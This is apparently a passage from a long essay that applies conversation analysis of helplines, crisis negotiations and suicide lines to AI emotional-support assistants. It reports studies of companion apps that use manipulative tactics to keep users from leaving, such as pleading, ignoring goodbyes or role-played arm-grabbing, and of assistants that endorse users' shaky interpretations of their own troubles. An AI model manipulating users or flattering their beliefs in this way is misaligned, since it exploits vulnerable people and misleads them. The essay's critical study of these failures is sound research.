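The caller sniffed, was silent for two seconds and began to sob. The officer asked whether he wanted a break for a moment, and he whispered "okay" through the sobs. After another 1.8 seconds he was sobbing again, and she tried to show empathy, saying that it was very hard "when they're not there with you isn't it", and that he was talking about it as well. The tag question "isn't it" left him to judge whether she was right, but she kept talking through the moment when he would have had to answer, which spared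 him from replying when he could hardly speak. Officers also talk past tag questions when a caller resists advice, but in those cases it leaves the caller less room to object.

The call continues in Jonathan Potter's account, which Quality Research International reproduces. After more sobbing, the officer said the father was doing what he could to protect and help them. The father whispered "I'm not there" and, after 3.2 seconds of silence, said he was sorry.

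Potter thinks the father was more likely apologizing for failing to keep up his side of the conversation than for crying in front of a stranger, because callers tend to apologize where they owe a response and haven't managed one. When the officer reassured him, the father could answer only in a broken whisper. The silence that followed gave him a chance to repeat it, but he couldn't.

The officer reassured him further by drawing on what he had already told her, that his son had thought of him as the person to contact and had turned to him for help. He managed a "yeh" and another whisper, sobbed, and apologised again. She told him it was okay. Then she made a second empathic turn, saying that it was distressing "but it's also quite a shock", and added "isn't it I guess". According to Hepburn and colleagues, she eventually got him back to his report.

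Much of what the officer said would look unremarkable on paper. Her first response was a single word, which was sympathetic only because of how and when she said it. She also repeated herself, which Hepburn and colleagues recommend because repeating a small set of responses keeps the call going while the caller can't contribute much. However, they chose this call because it is instructive, and we can't know whether the father would have recovered as well with a different officer.

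### Laughing and crying at once

Callers sometimes laugh while they are upset. In their 2023 study, Hepburn and Potter returned to the child protection calls and found laughter in or alongside the crying in five of 15 upset calls, recorded between 2000 and 2003.

In one helpline call, a girl was worried about a friend who was harming herself. The officer suggested that the school might put the friend in touch with a counsellor. The girl replied that her friend was a peer counsellor, laughing through the word "counsellor", and added in a trembling voice that her friend dealt with these things. The tremor showed how serious the situation was to her, and the laugh softened her objection to the officer's advice. The laugh also marked the awkward fact that the friend who needed help was herself a peer counsellor.

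The mother with the mortgage laughed in much the same way when she mentioned the mortgage, and again when she said she would have nowhere to live. Her voice trembled on words such as "can't". Hepburn and Potter argue that the laughter showed she knew how selfish she might sound for putting money before her daughter, while the tremor supported her case that she couldn't cope. They don't claim to know whether she felt two emotions at once. Their reading of these few seconds of talk is plausible, but it would be worth checking on more than five calls.

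The same combination probably turns up in AI support dialogues, but less completely, because people can type a laugh but not a tremor in the voice. If a woman writes "she says she hates me lol", the assistant can see that she is making light of the trouble but can't hear how bad it is. It shouldn't joke back, or ignore the "lol" and treat her as desperate. A reply like "Ouch. Has she said that before?" would let her decide how serious to be.

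### Stock empathy

An assistant that can't use its voice has to put its sympathy into words. The coding scheme in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) rests on this assumption. It defines sympathy as an explicit expression of sorrow or regret, such as "I'm really sorry to hear that you're feeling this way." By that definition, the officer's first "Okay" to the father would not count as sympathy.

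Language models express sympathy in a remarkably regular form, though written sympathy isn't itself a fault. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) divided supportive replies into ten kinds of move, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing, advising or asking a question, and looked for a common order. In the typical AI reply, the model may start by saying it is sorry. It then paraphrases the person's situation and validates their feelings, perhaps encourages them, and goes on to give advice and information.

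The pattern was derived from replies to 101 Reddit posts, then tested on newer models and 1,000 other posts. The table shows how many replies followed a longer version, in which advice and comfort keep alternating.

| Who wrote the replies | Share that followed the pattern |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 | 83–90% |
| People with a background in psychology | 40% |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 | 60–83% |
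| Reddit users | 6% |

The people with a psychology background paraphrased in 91% of their replies and gave advice in 89%, close to the models' rates, so these elements are ordinary in themselves. Some of the gap between the models and the Reddit users isn't a fault in the models, because 68% of the Reddit users described a similar experience of their own, which isn't part of the pattern and which an AI can't honestly do. The models differ in that they do the same things in the same order for nearly everyone. They rarely asked questions in the first set of replies, with rates of 11% for Llama 3.1, 6% for GPT-4 Turbo and 1% for Qwen2.5.

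A fixed opening is a problem when the message calls for something else. Suppose someone writes, "sorry this is all over the place, my dog died this morning". Her apology is like the father's, and "No need to be sorry. What was he called?" would accept it and give her an easy question to answer. The usual reply would tell her that losing a pet is incredibly painful, assure her that her grief is valid, though she hadn't asked, and then suggest a memorial.

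Models also repeat moves from one turn to the next more often than people do. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, calculated how likely a supporter was to repeat a move from their previous turn. The probability was 0.27 for people and between 0.50 and 0.56 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. A strength of the study is that it used 322 conversations with real users, but the models are now very old.

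Repetition isn't wrong in itself. The father's officer also repeated herself, because he was still sobbing and had given her almost nothing new to respond to. But when a user has just typed three paragraphs, another round of validation and advice may suggest that the assistant hasn't absorbed what they wrote. Zhan and colleagues also found that users were less willing to come back when a model repeated its moves more, though the correlation was modest.

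### Range and resistance

*HEART* (2026) compares the next replies that people and more than a dozen models wrote for the same 300 partial emotional-support conversations. It classifies the replies by 15 support strategies. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. People varied their approach more, with a gap of 60 percentage points between their most and least used strategies, compared with 71 to 80 for the families of models.

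An even spread of strategies isn't necessarily better, since a supporter who picked them at random would have one. The instructions to acknowledge feelings and write no more than three sentences may also have narrowed the models' range. The 20 dialogues in which the person seeking help was angry, sceptical or openly resistant are more telling. In these, the human writers more often named the tension or set a boundary, while the models tended to keep reassuring and solving problems. Models that had outperformed the average human on the ordinary dialogues only matched the average human on these. The sample is small and a language model wrote the hostile messages, but the result fits what other researchers found when simulated clients resisted advice.

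### Certainty about feelings

HEART's scoring guide shows how an AI can sound too certain when it expresses empathy. One example of a high-scoring reply tells someone who is stuck at home, "You're not lazy; you're exhausted and discouraged." The reply is kind and quite possibly right, but it omits half of an empathic turn by naming the person's feelings without presenting them as a guess. Someone who instead feels ashamed or bored would have to correct a supporter who has just defended them. Another example in the guide includes the missing half by starting with "it sounds like", so judges who follow the guide could reward either kind of reply.

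The test by Notsu and colleagues showed that models sometimes name an emotion the user hasn't mentioned. Such a guess can help someone who is struggling to describe how they feel, but the assistant needs to indicate what the guess is based on. In a text chat, "I can hear" would be false, but "from what you've written" would be accurate and would remind the user that the assistant knows nothing else about them.

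Assistants also make claims about their own feelings. *That Breaks My Heart* (Oliver, 2026) uses 12 conversations each with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude to examine how chatbots reply as if they had emotions or could understand the user's. People have to be careful with such claims too. Hepburn and Potter discuss a phone call in which Pat describes how her house burned down within half an hour. Her friend Penny says she doesn't know whether Pat is crying, but that she herself is, and laughs as she says it. The laugh softens Penny's claim to be more upset than Pat, who lost her home. An assistant that says a user's news breaks its heart makes much the same claim without softening it, and has nothing to support it.

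### Comfort, reframing and endorsement

Warm replies can differ in a way that matters more than their warmth. Suppose a man writes that his sister forgot his birthday because she has never cared about him. An assistant might respond in three ways:

- **Comfort:** "That must have hurt."
- **Reframing:** "Could she have had a lot on her mind this week?"
- **Endorsement:** "It's clear she doesn't value you."

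The endorsement sounds the most loyal, but it accepts his explanation of his sister's behaviour when all the assistant knows about her is what he has just said.

*What Users Cannot See* measures comfort, reframing and endorsement separately. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 to answer each of 2,991 Reddit posts with no special instructions, then as a close friend, then as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the replies for three components of each kind of response. The components of comfort appeared in 80% to 93% of replies, those of reframing in 68% to 85%, and those of endorsement in 19% to 40%.

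The model was more comforting in the role of a therapist or a friend than it was by default. The therapist role also made it reframe more and endorse less, while the friend role made it endorse more and reframe slightly less. These effects were small to moderate, at no more than half a standard deviation. The model also endorsed venting posts more than posts asking for advice, and the difference between the two roles was larger for venting posts.

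Ninety-four American adults rated some of the replies without knowing which role the model had played. They identified only 60% of the instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both found, and they rated the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful. The trained raters agreed with each other much less on endorsement than on comfort, so the 60% depends on a fairly uncertain standard.

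Endorsement can be what someone needs. The woman whose partner tracked her location needed to hear that this was abuse, and the officer was right to tell the father that he was doing what he could. Endorsement is most dangerous when the user's explanation is shaky and nobody else is there to question it. *Position* (2026) discusses reports of conversations in which users were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them, and the assistant kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting a mundane explanation. Relatives who read some of the exchanges said that users had come to treat ordinary supportive language as evidence for their interpretation. These are individual cases and can't show how common the problem is. *Position* attributes the problem to training on user preferences, which rewards affirmation. That explanation is more credible because readers had trouble spotting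 endorsement.

In practice, the three can occur separately. In OpenAI's example of a good reply to the man who thought aircraft were stealing his thoughts, ChatGPT comforted him and told him plainly that no aircraft could do this.

### When volunteers sound like robots

Human supporters can offer stock empathy too. Volunteers at Shout, a British text-message support service, can consult example messages when they feel stuck. According to Shout's *Case study 2*, dissatisfied texters often complain that the conversation felt robotic, scripted or impersonal. Some said they could tell when a volunteer was using a pre-written message.

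Shout measured how closely volunteers' replies matched the examples. The more a volunteer relied on them, the more likely the texter was to call the conversation robotic and rate it unhelpful. Shout responded with videos and workshops to help volunteers develop their own voice, and built a system that flags conversations likely to seem robotic for staff to review.

The examples may be only partly to blame. Volunteers are supposed to use the examples when they don't know what to say, so the examples probably appear most in conversations that are already going badly. Still, texters complained specifically about pre-written messages, which suggests the wording mattered too. Sue Wilkinson recommended a standard wording for the health charity's question about ethnicity, but callers probably don't expect an administrative question to sound personal.

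Complaints of this kind spiked around the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and have been increasing since. Shout, which doesn't use AI to talk to texters, suggests that people may have become more alert to validating language because they now associate it with chatbots. If so, the phrases that make an AI reply sound caring may be losing their effect, even when a person writes them.

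### If people rate AI as more empathic, is there a problem?

People who don't know who wrote a supportive message usually prefer the AI's. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite one review in which all 19 effects favoured AI and another in which 13 of 15 studies did. Their own raters scored the three earlier models between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, and the people with a psychology background 3.71. In HEART, human raters preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the human's in 35.8%, with the rest tied. (Some of HEART's researchers work for Hippocratic AI, whose own model came second in a separate ranking by AI judges, but that ranking didn't produce these figures.)

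*Empathy on Demand* (2026) extends the result to replies about verbal harassment. Participants rated AI replies about half a standard deviation higher than those of human experts for taking the person's perspective, and a full standard deviation higher for action orientation. The AI replies also offered more varied ways of coping. This is compatible with HEART's finding about range because the two studies counted different things. AI replies can suggest many ways to cope and still all follow the same structure, with the same paraphrase and validation before the suggestions.

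These results reflect more than a trick of style, because many people are bad at expressing empathy in writing. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people tried to support an AI playing someone in trouble. They generally reported feeling empathy but often failed to show it, and about 22% of what they wrote dismissed the other's feelings, turned the conversation to the writer or was otherwise a poor response. An AI that reliably avoids replies such as "You just need to move on" therefore responds better than some friends do.

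But knowing that a machine wrote a message changes how people receive it. Nautilus' *Your Chatbot Friend Is Only Pretending to Like You* describes a test in which the psychologist Anat Perry and her colleagues asked 1,000 people to share a recent emotional experience. They told half that ChatGPT would reply and half that a person would, but AI wrote every reply. Across experiments of this kind, people have found a message less empathic, and felt less heard, when they believed it came from an AI.

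Users of an AI assistant nearly always know they are talking to an AI, so blind ratings overstate how supported they are likely to feel. It is hard to say by how much, because the participants in these experiments hadn't chosen to confide in a machine. People who do choose to may mind less, and some may even prefer it because nobody is there to judge them. Better wording wouldn't remove the penalty, since it comes from the AI label rather than from how the reply works as a turn in a conversation.

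For a conversation analyst, the greater difficulty is that a rating of one message is little help in judging a sequence. Raters might well prefer a warm, well-written paragraph to "Okay take your time", but the paragraph would have been far too much for the father, who was struggling to get out a single word. Even HEART, which shows raters the conversation so far, evaluates only the next reply, so it doesn't test how a model handles the effects of what it said. Raters of single replies would also miss the repetition that Zhan and colleagues found, because a validating opening looks fine when seen only once.

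Researchers could ask the person who received the support to rate it. *SENSE-7* (2025) collected users' ratings of empathy for each reply and for the whole conversation, in 695 conversations between 109 office workers and AI models. These ratings are closer to what matters than a stranger's opinion, although people at work may rarely be as upset as helpline callers.

The user's next turn is another kind of evidence. Hazel, Brandt and colleagues (2026) used it in *Empathy as interactional accomplishment in clinical interactions with a conversational agent* to study calls from Dora, the voice assistant that phones patients after cataract surgery. When an earlier version asked patients how they were feeling, they typically waited more than a second and said "good". With a later version that used a language model and a more natural voice, some said "thank you for asking" or asked how Dora was.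 Hazel and colleagues take this as a sign that patients were starting to treat the call as a social occasion, in which empathy becomes possible.

The evidence for that is weak. Several parts of the system had changed at once, four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Dora, and "thank you for asking" may be just politeness. The patients were also answering a routine question at the start of a call, and none was crying. But the approach could be used with people who are distressed. If a user says she can't stop crying, her next message may show whether the assistant's reply made it easier for her to go on.

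## Suicide risk, refusals and ending the conversation

A user who can't stop crying may also be thinking about suicide. The assistant then has to find out how much danger she is in and put her in touch with someone who can reach her in person, but she may end the conversation before it does either. Call-takers face the same task and often reach the limits of what their service can do. Volunteers on a suicide line can't go to the caller's house, and emergency call-takers can send an ambulance but have other callers waiting.

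### Asking about suicide

Asking about suicide is the obvious first step, but a badly worded question can discourage an honest answer. Albury, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying, communicating, and de-escalating risk in high-stakes settings*, describe an analysis of 153 questions about suicide and self-harm that British clinicians put to patients. The questions were closed, and most were worded in a way that favoured the answer "no". Someone who had been asked such questions said, "You're not supposed to say yes to these questions." Words such as "any", "ever" and "at all" have this effect, as in "No thoughts of harming yourself at all?" A patient who has had such thoughts must contradict the clinician to say so.

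Albury and colleagues conclude that the wording biased patients towards reporting no thoughts of self-harm. Clinicians may also have chosen it for patients who already seemed at low risk, so recordings alone can't show how large the effect was. But the trial in which GPs asked about "something else" or "anything else" is independent evidence that such small words matter. The clinicians also had a reason to prefer the answer "no". They told their trainers they feared being called to a coroner's court if they identified a risk and the patient later died.

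An assistant has less excuse for a leading question, because its developers can work on the wording in advance. "Are you having thoughts of suicide?" is easier to answer with a yes than "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?", which invites the user to offer reassurance.

### Listening and sending help

Emergency call-takers need to know enough to send help, above all the location, while suicide lines give people a chance to talk. In *Approaching Institutional Boundaries*, Kevoe-Feldman and Iversen (2022) compared American 911 calls with calls to a Swedish suicide line and found missed opportunities on both, when a caller needed what the other service offers but the call-taker stuck to the usual routine.

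In other calls, emergency and suicide line call-takers did part of each other's job as well as their own. Emergency call-takers showed concern for the caller, which could be the only way to get a location, and suicide line call-takers found out where a caller was when they sensed that she needed an ambulance. One man rang an emergency line, heard that three other calls were waiting, said he would kill himself and hung up. He might have stayed on the line if the call-taker had shown concern for him.

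*Crisis negotiation techniques in interactional context* (Garcia, 2024) follows one 911 call turn by turn and shows how hard it is to do both at once. The armed caller had barricaded himself in an apartment where he had killed his nephew. He said he wanted to talk to somebody before he took his own life. The call-taker answered "okay sir" in a sing-song voice, told him to talk to her, and immediately began another question. "I'm trying to talk to you," he said, and they spoke over each other until she managed to ask for his apartment number.

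Garcia thinks the call-taker was justified in passing over the threat because she needed the address, and that ignoring it let her avoid judging the caller. The first point is fair, but the caller's next turn counts against the second, since he had accepted her invitation to talk and then found that she was asking him something else. She did keep him on the phone for 20 minutes before a police officer took over. Over the whole call, Garcia found that requests, changes of topic and short responses such as "okay" worked better than demands and interruptions.

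Suicide lines have the opposite difficulty. According to *Users’ Perspectives on Crisis Helplines in Relation to Professional Mental Health Services*, Sweden's Suicide Line gave its volunteers three days of training and expected them to offer emotional support without advice or practical help, but they often gave advice anyway. They probably couldn't always avoid it, because asking someone to ring a friend or move to another room is practical help.

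*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) examined 491 reports that call-takers on American crisis lines wrote about callers they had judged to be at imminent risk. Call-takers got the caller to cooperate in keeping themselves safe in 76.4% of these calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in 24.6%. (The figures add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably because a few calls involved both.) The call-takers may have overstated how much callers cooperated. Even so, these trained people usually got the caller's agreement, although they could send help over the caller's objections. An AI assistant generally can't send anyone, so it depends almost entirely on the user's cooperation.

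*Making sense of experiences in suicide helpline calls* (Iversen, 2021) examines how call-takers can offer empathy without endorsing suicidal thoughts. Suppose a caller says that dying is the only way out. The call-taker could reply, "It sounds as if you can't see another way out," which shows that she has understood the caller without agreeing. "There really is no way out, is there?" sounds just as sympathetic but endorses the caller's view. An assistant that tends to endorse users' explanations of their troubles could do serious harm here.

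### Why people in crisis reject "help"

Sikveland and Stokoe (2023), in *A cry for “help”?*, analysed 31 hours of recordings from 14 British police negotiations with people in suicidal crisis. The people in crisis typically rejected offers of help, although the phrase "a cry for help" suggests they would welcome them. Negotiators made progress when they proposed that matters could be "sorted out", or turned help into something the person could do for themselves.

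| What the negotiator offers | Invented example | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Help | "We're here to help you." | The person typically rejected it |
| A way of sorting things out | "We can get the business with your flat sorted out." | The negotiation moved forward |
| Something the person can do | "You could tell the housing officer what you've just told me." | The negotiation moved forward |

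According to Garcia's summary of the study, the last kind of proposal seemed the most productive. The abstract idea of help may be part of the problem, because it doesn't specify what would happen next. It also implies that the person can't manage. A man who has refused help for an hour can agree to sort out his flat without retracting his refusal.

Chula Rupasinha, a former police negotiator, makes a similar point about saving face in The Psychologist's *How do you get someone in crisis to choose life?* (2023). He thinks people who hold out are often looking for an excuse to change their minds. Laura Burns, who trained negotiators for Police Scotland, describes asking a woman in Dundee to move to safety for a moment so that an ambulance could get past to a man having a heart attack. Burns says she hadn't planned this, but the woman, who saw herself as a carer, moved and then walked away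 from danger.

Scottish negotiators have also tried "speak" instead of "talk". One reported that during a siege he met no resistance when he suggested "you and I speaking about what's happened". This is one anecdote, and the evidence for the training as a whole is not much stronger. Stokoe and Sikveland trained every Metropolitan Police negotiator in 2017, and negotiators later credited the new wording with better outcomes, but Albury and colleagues acknowledge that nobody formally measured its effect. Most negotiations already ended safely, so an improvement would be hard to detect.

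The findings apply only partly to AI. A person in a police negotiation often hasn't asked to talk and has officers standing nearby, whereas the user of an AI assistant has chosen to write to it and may not mind the word "help". The more useful lesson is to suggest something specific. "Could you ask your sister to come over tonight?" gives the user something she can accept, refuse or change, which "I'm here to help" does not.

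### Challenging the person's reasoning

Sikveland, Kevoe-Feldman and Stokoe (2020), in *Overcoming suicidal persons’ resistance using productive communicative challenges during police crisis negotiations*, found that challenging a suicidal person can work, although standard guidance is to build rapport and avoid challenges. They studied British police negotiations and American 911 calls in which people resisted the negotiation itself. Some negotiators questioned the reasoning behind the resistance, then used the person's answer in their next turn.

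In the discussion published in The Psychologist, Heidi Kevoe-Feldman describes a caller who mentioned that his girlfriend was going to have a baby. The call-taker asked whether that wasn't a reason to stay alive. The call-taker was using something the caller had mentioned himself rather than a general argument for living, so dismissing the question would have meant dismissing something he evidently cared about.

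Colin Harper of Police Scotland describes a riskier case. A man threatened to end his life if the negotiators mentioned his mother again. They stopped to confer, and Harper decided they had to bring her up because she plainly mattered to him. One of them told the man, "it sounds like your Mom's really important to you", then stayed silent to see how he responded. He began to talk about her and came to safety soon afterwards.

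The negotiator's turn is a challenge because it raises the forbidden subject at all. It hardly looks like one, since it has the same form as the empathic turns on the child protection line. The negotiators had already been talking with him, could watch his reaction and could back off if he became more agitated.

Building an assistant that copies this would be unwise. If a woman already believes her daughter would be better off without her, asking what her daughter would feel may hurt her badly, and the assistant wouldn't know unless she wrote back. An assistant can use what a user says more gently, by treating the people she mentions as people who might help. Designers shouldn't conclude from the negotiation research that arguing with suicidal users is good practice.

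### Refusing without alienating the caller

Compassion in Dying, a British charity, supports people in making decisions about the end of life. Callers sometimes ask for information about a Swiss clinic that provides assisted suicide. The charity doesn't give it, because assisting a suicide is illegal in England and Wales and the charity might be prosecuted.

Hepburn and colleagues reproduce a call in which the refusal went badly. The call-taker said "we're not able to" supply that kind of information. The caller accepted this at once and asked who could. The call-taker replied that he didn't know how to get it, and apologised. She gave an exasperated "oh", said that she wasn't blaming him, and then objected to the implication that she was doing something wrong.

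People usually give a reason when they refuse, but the call-taker had said only that he was unable to do what she asked. The caller had to guess the reason and apparently settled on disapproval. His second answer made things worse because it was hard to believe. Someone who works on an end-of-life helpline probably knows how to find out about a famous clinic, and the caller had good reason to think so.

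Sue Wilkinson, who studied more than 200 of the charity's calls, recommended training call-takers in two techniques from the calls that went better. The first is to acknowledge the request, for instance with "I think a lot of people feel that way". The second is to give a reason, starting with "the difficulty is" and then explaining the law simply. The caller gets no more information, but she can tell that the call-taker isn't judging her. Hepburn and colleagues don't say how often these techniques worked, so they are best seen as promising.

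Another option is to recast the question, as the nurses on Australia's Child Health Line did with medical questions. If a mother asks whether her feverish baby needs antibiotics, a nurse can't tell her, but can help her feed and settle him. This is useful as long as the nurse also refers the mother to someone who can answer her question, since otherwise she may go away reassured about the wrong thing.

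AI assistants refuse requests too, and a suicidal user may ask for information that an assistant must never give. "I can't help with that" resembles the charity's first refusal and may be untrue in the same way, since the user knows the assistant has read an enormous amount. A better reply would refuse just as firmly but give the real reason and keep talking with the user, as in "I won't give you that, because you could die. Has something happened today?"

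An assistant should be equally honest when it redirects a question. If a user asks whether she can stop taking her antidepressants, the assistant can offer to help her explain the side effects to her doctor. But it must also say plainly that she and her doctor have to make the decision together, and that stopping suddenly can be risky.

### How AI models respond to messages about suicide

The largest set of figures comes from Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*. They collected about 2,000 messages from public mental health datasets and sent each one three times to five models released in 2024 and 2025. An LLM judge, a language model used to label or score conversations, rated every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), following a guide that psychologists, practitioners and people with experience of mental illness helped write.

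The table shows the share of replies that received the lowest possible score. The middle two columns cover the 380 messages about suicidal thoughts and the 139 about self-harm. The last column covers all the messages, about 60% of which showed no sign of a crisis.

| Model | Suicidal thoughts | Self-harm | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.35% | 1.20% | 0.26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.96% | 1.92% | 0.51% |
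| GPT-4o mini | 1.14% | 2.88% | 0.47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.19% | 4.80% | 0.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 6.40% | 17.51% | 2.79% |

The overall figures look reassuring mainly because most of the messages were harmless. On self-harm, about one in six of Grok's replies got the lowest score, compared with about one in 80 of GPT-5 nano's. GPT-5 nano is the smallest model in its family, so a model doesn't have to be huge to do fairly well on this test. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the differences more to safety work than to size.

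They also found weaknesses in all five models. The replies were often formulaic or poorly matched to what the user had said, and the models had trouble with indirect signs of risk. Someone who writes "I've given my dog to the neighbour and I feel calmer than I have in months" hasn't mentioned suicide, but the message might worry a friend, and an assistant should treat it as a possible sign of risk.

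The scores deserve some caution. GPT-4o mini was both the judge and one of the models tested, though it doesn't seem to have favoured its own replies, since they received the lowest average score. Its scores were within one point of the human experts' scores 84% of the time, while the two experts' scores were that close to each other 95% of the time. The lowest score also covers faults that differ greatly in severity, from encouraging suicide to overlooking signs that the user might be a child.

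For a conversation analyst, the larger problem is how the researchers prepared the messages. When a dataset contained a whole conversation, they combined only the user's turns into a single message. The models were therefore answering things that people had said in response to somebody else. The test can't show whether a model would have asked a good question after the first turn, or noticed by the tenth that the user was getting worse.

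When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, it reported that clinicians had found 52% fewer undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm from the new model than from GPT-4o. In its automated test of more than 1,000 conversations on these subjects, 91% of the new model's replies met the company's own standards, up from 77% for the earlier version of GPT-5. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for both evaluations, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

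Outside the model, OpenAI also gave users easier access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take a break in long sessions. Companies have since replaced all these models, so neither set of figures describes what users would encounter today.

Tests of single replies also miss what builds up over weeks. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who already used general-purpose assistants for emotional support. Many had started with practical tasks such as drafting emails and drifted into personal matters without noticing. Vecchione and colleagues argue that safety work focused on moments of crisis overlooks this growing reliance. A sample this small and selective can't show how common the drift is, but the study does show that a crisis message may arrive in the middle of a long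 relationship with the assistant.

### A hotline number and a fitted referral

Responses to messages about suicide usually include a crisis line number. Whether this helps depends partly on what the person has already said. For example, a woman might write late at night, "I keep thinking they'd all be better off without me. I can't afford a therapist and I can't ring anyone, my husband's asleep next to me."

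A standard reply would express sympathy, give her a number to call, and urge her to contact a therapist or someone she trusts. She has just ruled out two of these. A fitted reply might be, "Are you in danger of acting on that tonight? There are free crisis lines you can text without making a sound. Which country are you in, so I can find the right one?" This reply is shorter, asks about immediate danger, takes account of her finances and her sleeping husband, and prompts her to write back.

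People who confide in an AI have often already tried the standard suggestions. One participant in Vecchione's study couldn't afford $200 for therapy, or even an online service's reduced rate. Another held back from friends because she thought people got tired of someone who was always complaining. If an assistant replied "Please talk to a therapist or a loved one," neither would learn anything new, and they might feel that it hadn't been listening.

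The scoring guide used by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues does reward referrals that suit the person. For suicidal thoughts, a top score requires resources appropriate to the person's age and location, a check for immediate risk, a question about whether they have a crisis plan, encouragement to contact someone, and a follow-up. These steps are all sensible, but not in a single reply, and a call-taker would leave out whatever the caller had already covered.

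If a user writes that he has already hurt himself, or is about to, the first line of the assistant's reply should tell him to call emergency services and give the number. The assistant can consider how well the referral suits his situation afterwards. The 911 call-taker was right to ask for the apartment number before letting the caller talk, because he could have hung up at any moment. A user can close the app just as suddenly, but an emergency number in the first reply will already be on his screen. A clumsy referral may annoy someone who didn't need it, but that is a smaller risk than letting someone die for lack of one.

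This defence is weaker for the fifth referral than for the first. If the woman replies that she texted the crisis line and has been waiting for 40 minutes, her reply shows that the referral didn't work, so sending the same number again would be a failure. The assistant could refer her to another service, help her decide whether to wake her husband, or keep talking with her while she waits.

A referral can serve the company as well as the user. Rupasinha points out that police negotiators also have to protect their force. If an officer never says "don't do it" and the person dies, the family may sue. A hotline number in the transcript may protect an AI company in the same way. The number may still be good advice, but this protection gives companies a reason to be satisfied once it has appeared, whether or not the user could use it.

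### How helpline conversations end

Before people say goodbye on the phone, one of them usually offers to end the call, with something like "Okay, well, thanks for that", and the other either agrees or brings up something new. Conversation analysts call this a preclosing. It gives both speakers a last chance to raise anything they haven't mentioned, which on a helpline may be the most important thing.

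The person who starts a conversation usually makes the first move to end it. *Counseling online and over the phone* (Stommel and te Molder, 2015) compares closings in Dutch phone and text counselling. A client who acknowledges the advice, for instance by saying she'll try it, shows that she has got what she came for, and both sides can move towards goodbye. Clients in text chat often didn't acknowledge the advice, so the counsellor couldn't tell whether they were resisting it, playing a prank or still typing.

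Counsellors then asked questions such as "Have I answered your questions?" or "Can you work with this?" to check whether the client was satisfied and, if she was, to invite her to end the chat. This didn't always work, and Stommel and te Molder think that helps to explain why counsellors find chat harder than the phone. A client who types "okay" in reply to "Can you work with this?" may mean that she can, or that she has given up.

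An assistant faces the same uncertainty but has less need to resolve it, because it can leave a conversation open for days, while a counsellor must end one session before starting another. In most conversations it could answer "thanks" with "You're welcome" and let the user go. A general assistant that adds "Would you like me to draft a message to your sister as well?" makes a new offer that calls for an answer. The offer may be useful, but if every reply ends with one, the user never gets a turn that lets the conversation end. Vecchione and colleagues list weak mechanisms for disengaging among the features that kept their participants relying on assistants.

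### When a chatbot won't say goodbye

Some companion apps, which sell an ongoing relationship with an AI character, try to stop users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short chats on each of six apps, ending each chat with a goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 13.5% on Chai, 26.5% on Character.ai, 31% on Replika and 59% on PolyBuzz, the highest of the five. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for well-being, used no manipulative tactics.

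The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading, ignoring the goodbye and, in role-play, physically holding the user back. The user's side was simulated and each chat lasted only four exchanges, so the figures show how readily the apps use these tactics but not how often real users encounter them. In three sets of real conversations, only 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, though people who had chatted for longer were more likely to give one.

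De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In May 2025, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and the adults could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average further time |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.2 | 16 seconds |
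| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 seconds |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 1.6 | 63 seconds |
| Protesting that the user hadn't answered | 1.5 | 55 seconds |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 seconds |
| Pleading that it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 seconds |

Enjoyment didn't keep people in the conversation. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which a participant wrote again after a manipulative reply. About three-quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and over 40% were polite about it. One reassured the pleading companion that it had been "more than enough".

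Everyone in this group who heard that the companion had one more thing to say responded with curiosity, often in words like "Sure what is it?" De Freitas and colleagues attribute this to the information gap the line creates. A conversation analyst would add that the line is a pre-sequence to an announcement, and that "What is it?" is the normal reply, even from someone who isn't curious. The users may have been curious, but it would also have been rude to leave at that point.

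The participants were paid volunteers talking to a character they had just met, and nothing suggests that they were in distress. A lonely person who has confided in a companion for months might find it much harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore the pleading. In a further experiment, the tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, so using them may not benefit the companies in the long run.

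"Before you go" is sometimes a legitimate way to delay a goodbye. Sue Wilkinson recommended nearly the same words for introducing the health charity's monitoring questions. If a user who spoke of suicide an hour ago types "anyway, goodnight", the assistant has good reason to keep her talking for one more turn and ask, "Before you go, is your sister still coming over tonight?" If she says that her sister is already at the door, it should say goodnight.

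## When a difference from human practice is a fault

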